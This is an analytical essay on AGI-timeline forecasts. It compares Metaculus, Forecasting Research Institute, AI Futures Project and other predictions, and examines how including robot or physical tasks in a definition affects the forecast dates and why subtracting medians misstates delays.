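Suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which AI meets the cognitive criteria in 2027, 2029 or 2036 and the physical criteria in 2030, 2037 or 2038. The table pairs these dates in three ways and gives the delay in brackets.

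| Cognitive date | Physical date, same order | Physical date, opposite order | Physical date, mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2030 (3 years) | 2038 (11 years) | 2038 (11 years) |
| 2029 | 2037 (8 years) | 2037 (8 years) | 2030 (1 year) |
| 2036 | 2038 (2 years) | 2030 (none) | 2037 (1 year) |
| **Median delay** | **3 years** | **8 years** | **1 year** |

In all three cases the cognitive median is 2029 and the median for AGI is 2037, so subtracting one from the other always gives eight years. But the median delay is eight years in one case, three in another, and one in the mixed order. Because the mixed order gives the shortest delay, the "tied together" and "opposed" cases don't set the limits for the delay, although they do for the date of AGI. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) notes a similar problem in studies of medical and social treatments.

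Economists face this problem when they measure the effect of a job-training programme. They can compare the median earnings of participants and non-participants, but they never see the same person both with and without the training. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, explain that even a very large experiment reveals only the two separate distributions, which don't determine the median of the individual differences. *Limits of Approximating the Median Treatment Effect* (2024) proves that estimating this median is infeasible without further assumptions. Two published AGI forecasts have the same limitation, since neither shows which robot dates go with which software dates.

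In the first example, if the dates are independent, the chance that robots meet their criteria first is between 22% and 41%, in which case the physical requirement causes no delay. A single figure of "about six years" leaves out that possibility.

The more useful number depends on the question. Athey and Imbens suggest that a policymaker who must choose one treatment for everyone needs only the two separate distributions. Similarly, someone deciding which definition of AGI to forecast can compare the medians. But someone planning for a period when AI does office work and people still do manual work needs to know the delay.

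casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked Metaculus forecasters directly how long superintelligence would take to follow weakly general AI, and in October 2025 their estimate was 32.6 months. That month, the median date for general AI, which includes assembling a model car, was more than five years after the median date for Anthony's weakly general question. Subtracting one median from the other can't show how long any forecaster expects to wait for the car. Reading the difference as a delay would imply that superintelligence will probably arrive before an AI can assemble the car. Some forecasters may believe that, but far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence.

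## What forecasts with and without physical tasks show

To measure how a physical requirement affects AGI forecasts, one would ask the same forecasters to date AGI under two definitions that differ only in whether they include a robot task. Published forecasts only approximate this, because they usually differ in other criteria too or come from different people.

### Metaculus's two questions

Two Metaculus questions come closest to comparing forecasts with and without physical tasks. Anthony's question on weakly general AI doesn't require a robot, while Barnett's on general AI requires a robot that can build a model Ferrari. The table shows the median forecasts for both questions on the same days, with interquartile ranges in brackets for some.

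| Forecast made on | Weakly general AI | General AI, with the model car | Difference between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 years |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | 5 years 8 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | 4 years 8 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | 3 years 2 months |

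In the year to October 2026, the median for general AI moved about two years and seven months earlier, while the median for Anthony's question on weakly general AI moved by only six weeks, so nearly all of the narrowing came from the general AI question, which involves a robot. By early December, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved again, to 15 April 2030. The gap between the two medians is now about two years and seven months if the weakly general median has stayed at its October date, and larger if that median has also moved earlier.

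Forecasters may have become more confident about robots. Figure's trial in 30 homes and the first reports of GPT-6 Astra controlling robot arms both came in September, between the last two rows of the table. But forecasters may have been thinking of other things. Metaculus users can post factors that they think will hasten or delay an event. The 12 most prominent ones for general AI include funding, chip exports, regulation and a war over Taiwan, but none is about robots.

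The forecast date has also moved a long way for no obvious physical reason. In February 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was 4 April 2030, only 11 days from the median in December 2026. In between, the median moved more than three years later and then back, although robots did not get worse in 2025. That swing is as large as the current difference between the two questions, which suggests that much of the movement comes from general optimism or pessimism about AI.

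The other criteria distort the comparison in both directions. General AI has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, which probably makes its date later, so the gap between the two dates overstates the effect of the robotics requirement. Weakly general AI has to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play, which may make its date later and the gap too small. Ethan Mollick counted that game as the only criterion left to meet. If he is right, forecasters are partly predicting when a developer will choose to test a system on the game under the question's rules.

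On 26 October, the Metaculus forecast still gave a 25% chance that a system had met the weakly general question's criteria by 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier. Some forecasters evidently thought that an existing system might turn out to qualify, or had not updated their answers. The two questions also had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters, so the two groups cannot be identical.

A year after the October 2025 figures, Metaculus forecasts for superintelligence and for general AI, which includes the model car task, were still hard to reconcile. Forecasters expected superintelligence 28.1 months after weakly general AI, but their median date for general AI was 38 months after their median date for weakly general AI.

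### Replacing the car with a video game

A 2022 tournament came close to removing only the physical task. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another.

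Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, lists the tournament's criteria for "advanced AI". A unified system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level problems from APPS, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The first three criteria closely resemble Barnett's, while the fourth replaces the car task with a video game.

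The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, when Metaculus's median for general AI was 2040. Without the robot task, the superforecasters' median was 2060, and they gave a 90% chance that the date would fall between 2035 and 2120. The experts' median was 2046. The median forecasts without the robot task were therefore 6 to 20 years later than the Metaculus median with it.

Most of this difference must come from who was answering, unless participants thought the game was harder than the car, which seems unlikely. The superforecasters' and experts' answers to the same question were 14 years apart, even after months of discussion. That is more than four times the latest difference between the two Metaculus questions. The groups were also small, with at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answering this question.

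After the tournament, the institute asked participants about a much broader definition of AGI. It would be met if cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, including manual labour, or if AI had caused an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters gave AGI in this sense only a 13% chance by 2070, although their median date for advanced AI had been 2060.

This comparison is better evidence that the definition matters, because both answers came from the same pool of people. But besides robots, the broader definition requires AI that is cheap and can do every kind of office work. The follow-up survey had 78 superforecasters, offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion, so some of the difference may come from how the institute collected the answers.

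The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The question lists no tasks, so robotic abilities count only if Bostrom thinks they should. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would affirm it by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100, while experts gave 45.5% and 85%.

Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, used a definition based entirely on conversation, in which an AGI must pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts on various topics. According to Hadshar, in January 2023 the group gave such a system a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, the median is about 2042. That is two years later than the date Metaculus gave a few months earlier for a definition that included a task involving a car.

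A reader commenting on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* asked for forecasts of economic output as well, because anyone can check them over time. The reader expected output to lag behind the best systems' abilities. Measuring output would include manual work again, since much of the economy depends on it, but the results would also reflect how long companies take to adopt AI.

### A date of 2050 without any robots

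The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers to a question about AGI that panelists received between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI had to be a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

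- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that the occupation involves. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The definition excludes occupations that are mainly physical, as well as the physical tasks in other occupations. A roofer's job doesn't count at all, while an accountant's job counts except for physical tasks such as visiting a warehouse.

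The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Those years are *conditional*, meaning they exclude futures in which the panel doesn't agree by 2100. A forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives by 2100, thinks the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so the ordinary median would be about 2057. This is approximate because the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other.

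In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1.7% chance that general AI would arrive after 2199, so leaving out those outcomes would barely change their median forecast.

In June 2026, a few weeks after the panel's survey, Metaculus's median forecast for general AI was February 2033. The panel's date was 17 years later, or about 24 years later after removing the condition, even though Metaculus's definition requires a robot and the panel's does not. The panel's bar is much higher in other ways. A system could meet Barnett's criteria by talking well, passing exams, writing short programs and building a car, yet still do worse than a good tax lawyer or film editor. The panel's definition requires it to beat highly skilled people in every such occupation, so falling short in one is enough to delay AGI.

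The panel's rule for settling the question also adds delay. A company might keep a qualifying system for internal use, so it wouldn't be commercially available. Even after its release, most panelists would have to be convinced that it qualifies.

Forecasts also depend on who is on the panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The panel was much more cautious than the leaders of AI companies.

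So far, that caution has made the panel's forecasts too slow. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040. OpenAI disclosed a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The panel's forecasts for software were slow too. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

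Other forecasters made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are a good reason to expect the panel's AGI before 2050, but a weaker reason to bring forward a forecast for robots, since Lee's experience with delivery robots suggests that such forecasts can be too early. If people tend to expect software advances too late and robots too early, the delay between the two will be longer than their forecasts imply.

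### Every task and every occupation

The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked separately when AI could do every task and every occupation, both of which include physical work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

Adding robots does not explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Some respondents may have pictured short, well-defined pieces of work when they read "task" and a whole career of judgement and responsibility when they read "occupation". They may also have considered whether society would let machines take over, although the question was whether machines could do the work.

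AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both versions instead of presenting the task version alone. It also shows the middle half of respondents' individual curves, so readers can see how much respondents disagreed. Combining the answers makes sense if both versions try to describe the same event. The combined date differs from the date either wording gives, but reporting it may be more honest than quoting 2047 and leaving out 2116.

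The researchers gave these answers in autumn 2023, about three years before GPT-6 Astra, so the effect of the wording is more durable evidence than the dates. A similar effect could be present in any comparison between a forecast with robots and one without them, and nobody would notice it if each question were asked with only one wording.

A prediction market on Manifold used another definition, that AGI can perform any *intellectual* task that a human can. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that these differences in criteria could explain why Manifold and Metaculus gave different dates. The word "intellectual" excludes the model car task, but a judge must still decide almost everything else about what qualifies as AGI.

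### The same forecaster on office work and factories

Comparing one person's dates for two milestones avoids the differences between groups of forecasters. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra proposed milestones suited to this comparison, based on what would happen to a field if all the people in it disappeared. A field reaches *adequacy* when machines could keep it going without people, however badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when it would do better without the people. Farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors would stand idle if nobody drove or directed them.

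Cotra applied these thresholds to AI research, which people can do at a computer, and to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. Precise definitions matter most to people who think powerful AI is only a few years away. Planned Obsolescence points out that choosing a different definition can double or triple the number of years they forecast.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives Cotra's median forecasts for parity and those of the post's author, who works on AI safety.

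| Forecaster | AI research | Physical milestone | Difference between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Early 2030 | Mid 2032, AI production | About 2½ years |
| Author of the Redwood Research post | Early 2031 | Late 2034, AI production and war | About 3¾ years |

Both physical milestones are far more demanding than building a model car. The author's version covers mining, construction and manufacturing, and requires factories that can run without people. Even so, both forecasters expected only a few years between the two milestones. In Cotra's account, AI that has taken over AI research would learn new skills, including controlling robots, from much less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mainly be building enough machines and installing AI in enough places.

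Here too, the difference is only partly physical. AI production involves research in energy, materials and hardware, and the second forecaster's milestone adds military strategy. An AI could reach parity in AI research before it reached parity in these other kinds of mental work.

The same author's median forecast for an AI that beats top human experts at essentially all *remote* work, including remote research, is around the second half of 2034. That is about three and a half years after the median for AI research parity, and almost the same date as the one for autonomous factories. For this forecaster, raising the standard of mental work from parity to beating the best experts delays the date about as much as adding mines, factories and armies.

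The author warns that the difference between two medians exaggerates the usual wait between milestones. The medians for research parity and for the expert-beating AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if research parity comes before 2035, the author's median wait between them is only about 1.75 years. This is partly because an early first milestone suggests rapid progress, so the second should follow quickly. If the physical milestone behaves the same way, the wait for it would usually be shorter than the table suggests.

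Other people expect AI to take far longer to handle physical work. In Cotra and Lee's discussion of AI that could sustain itself without people, Cotra recalled Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within 10 years. Lee's median for self-sufficient AI was 50 years. The 10-year figure isn't a median, so the difference between the two isn't a forecast of the delay, but Lee clearly expects robots, repairs and factories to take decades longer than the cognitive abilities. Cotra and Lee agree fairly well about software, and their dates differ mainly because they disagree about how long the physical work will take.

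The AI researcher Ege Erdil is somewhere in between. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation, which presumably includes manual work. Erdil also expects AI to control robots well enough by next year to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

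### Forecasts that leave robots out

The earliest dates come from forecasters who ask only about work at a computer. Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts several stages in the automation of AI research. Before 2024, he gave 2027 as his median year for when AI could automate 99% of "currently fully remote jobs", according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The word "currently" excludes physical work that people later learn to do remotely.

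The group's more recent forecasts use other milestones. One is an automated coder, defined as AI good enough that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software development. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the group's dates much earlier on 10 November. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress, all of the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, and he put the chance of this milestone arriving before 2029 at 50%.

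The main reason was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

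Members of the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that *top-expert-dominating AI*, their term for AI able to automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as better than top experts at "virtually all tasks", which would include surgery and plumbing if read literally. "White-collar" describes what they mean more accurately, and it doesn't require robots.

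Some readers thought the update went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Mowshowitz also distinguished the date when AI has an ability from the date when it has some effect on the physical world, and saw good reasons to forecast both.

The group's definitions don't require a robot, but the update still affected a forecast that does. Metaculus users listed the update among the developments that should hasten general AI, which the forecast defines as including the ability to assemble a model car. They may have reasoned that automated researchers would soon improve robots, or they may not have been thinking about the model car.

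### Scenarios that bundle robots with everything else

In its first survey, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Each scenario combined many things AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people used it for them. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and make a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label. Household robots could make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they would be slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance.

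On average, experts predicted that in 2030, 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for what had happened and 28% would choose the slow one. That leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

Critics objected that even the slowest scenario assumed a lot of progress. Panelists who expected less had no separate option, and Metaculus forecasters did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032. A researcher who co-wrote the panel's report, speaking unofficially, replied that panelists had to choose only the *best* match, so the slow scenario also covered slower worlds. Some panelists instead complained that the slow scenario had already come true.

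The critics' worry about robots now looks overstated. By February 2026, Figure had shown a robot loading and unloading a dishwasher, and Edinburgh's robot arm had already made coffee in a laboratory kitchen. These demonstrations come close to the scenario because it allowed a familiar environment and some human help, but they don't show that robots can do the chores cheaply and reliably.

Another criticism was that it was unclear what the percentages meant. The question asked for a share of votes, but the institute first reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose a panelist sees a 51% chance that progress will be so rapid that everyone chooses the rapid scenario, and a 49% chance that nobody chooses it. The most likely vote share is 100%, the average is 51%, and it isn't obvious which to enter. The institute later changed its report to describe the answers as predicted votes.

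The bundling of software and robotics into each scenario is a more serious problem for measuring the effect of a physical requirement. A panelist who expected brilliant software and clumsy robots had to choose one scenario for both. Two panelists could choose the moderate scenario for different reasons, one expecting slow robots and the other mediocre software, and their answers would look identical.

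### The dates side by side

Forecasts that include physical tasks do not consistently give earlier or later dates than those that omit them. Among forecasts made in 2026, the one with the earliest predicted date and one of those with the latest both leave out robots. The dates below are medians unless the table gives a probability.

| Definition | Physical content | Threshold | Forecasters | Date |
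|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | None | Better than a team of the best human researchers without AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | None | Can automate all white-collar work | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Weakly general AI | None | Four tests, including a video game | About 1,800 Metaculus users, October 2026 | September 2027 |
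| General AI | Build a model car | Four tests, including the car | About 1,900 Metaculus users, December 2026 | April 2030 |
| AI research parity | None | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | Cotra; author of the Redwood Research post, early 2026 | Early 2030; early 2031 |
| Parity in AI production, with war added in the second forecast | Mining, construction, manufacturing | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people | Cotra; author of the Redwood Research post, early 2026 | Mid 2032; late 2034 |
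| Full automation | Presumably all manual work | Not stated | Erdil, November 2026 | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Excluded | Beats the 90th percentile on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | Experts; superforecasters, April and May 2026 | 2050; 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Everything needed to maintain and expand the AI population | No human help | Cotra; Lee, 2026 | More likely than not within 10 years; 50 years |
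| Every task | All manual tasks | Better and cheaper than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | All manual occupations | Better and cheaper than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| Samotsvety's AGI | None | Passes a Turing test against a top-5% person with expert help | Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 |
| XPT's advanced AI | None | Four tests, including a video game | Experts; superforecasters, October 2022 | 2046; 2060 |
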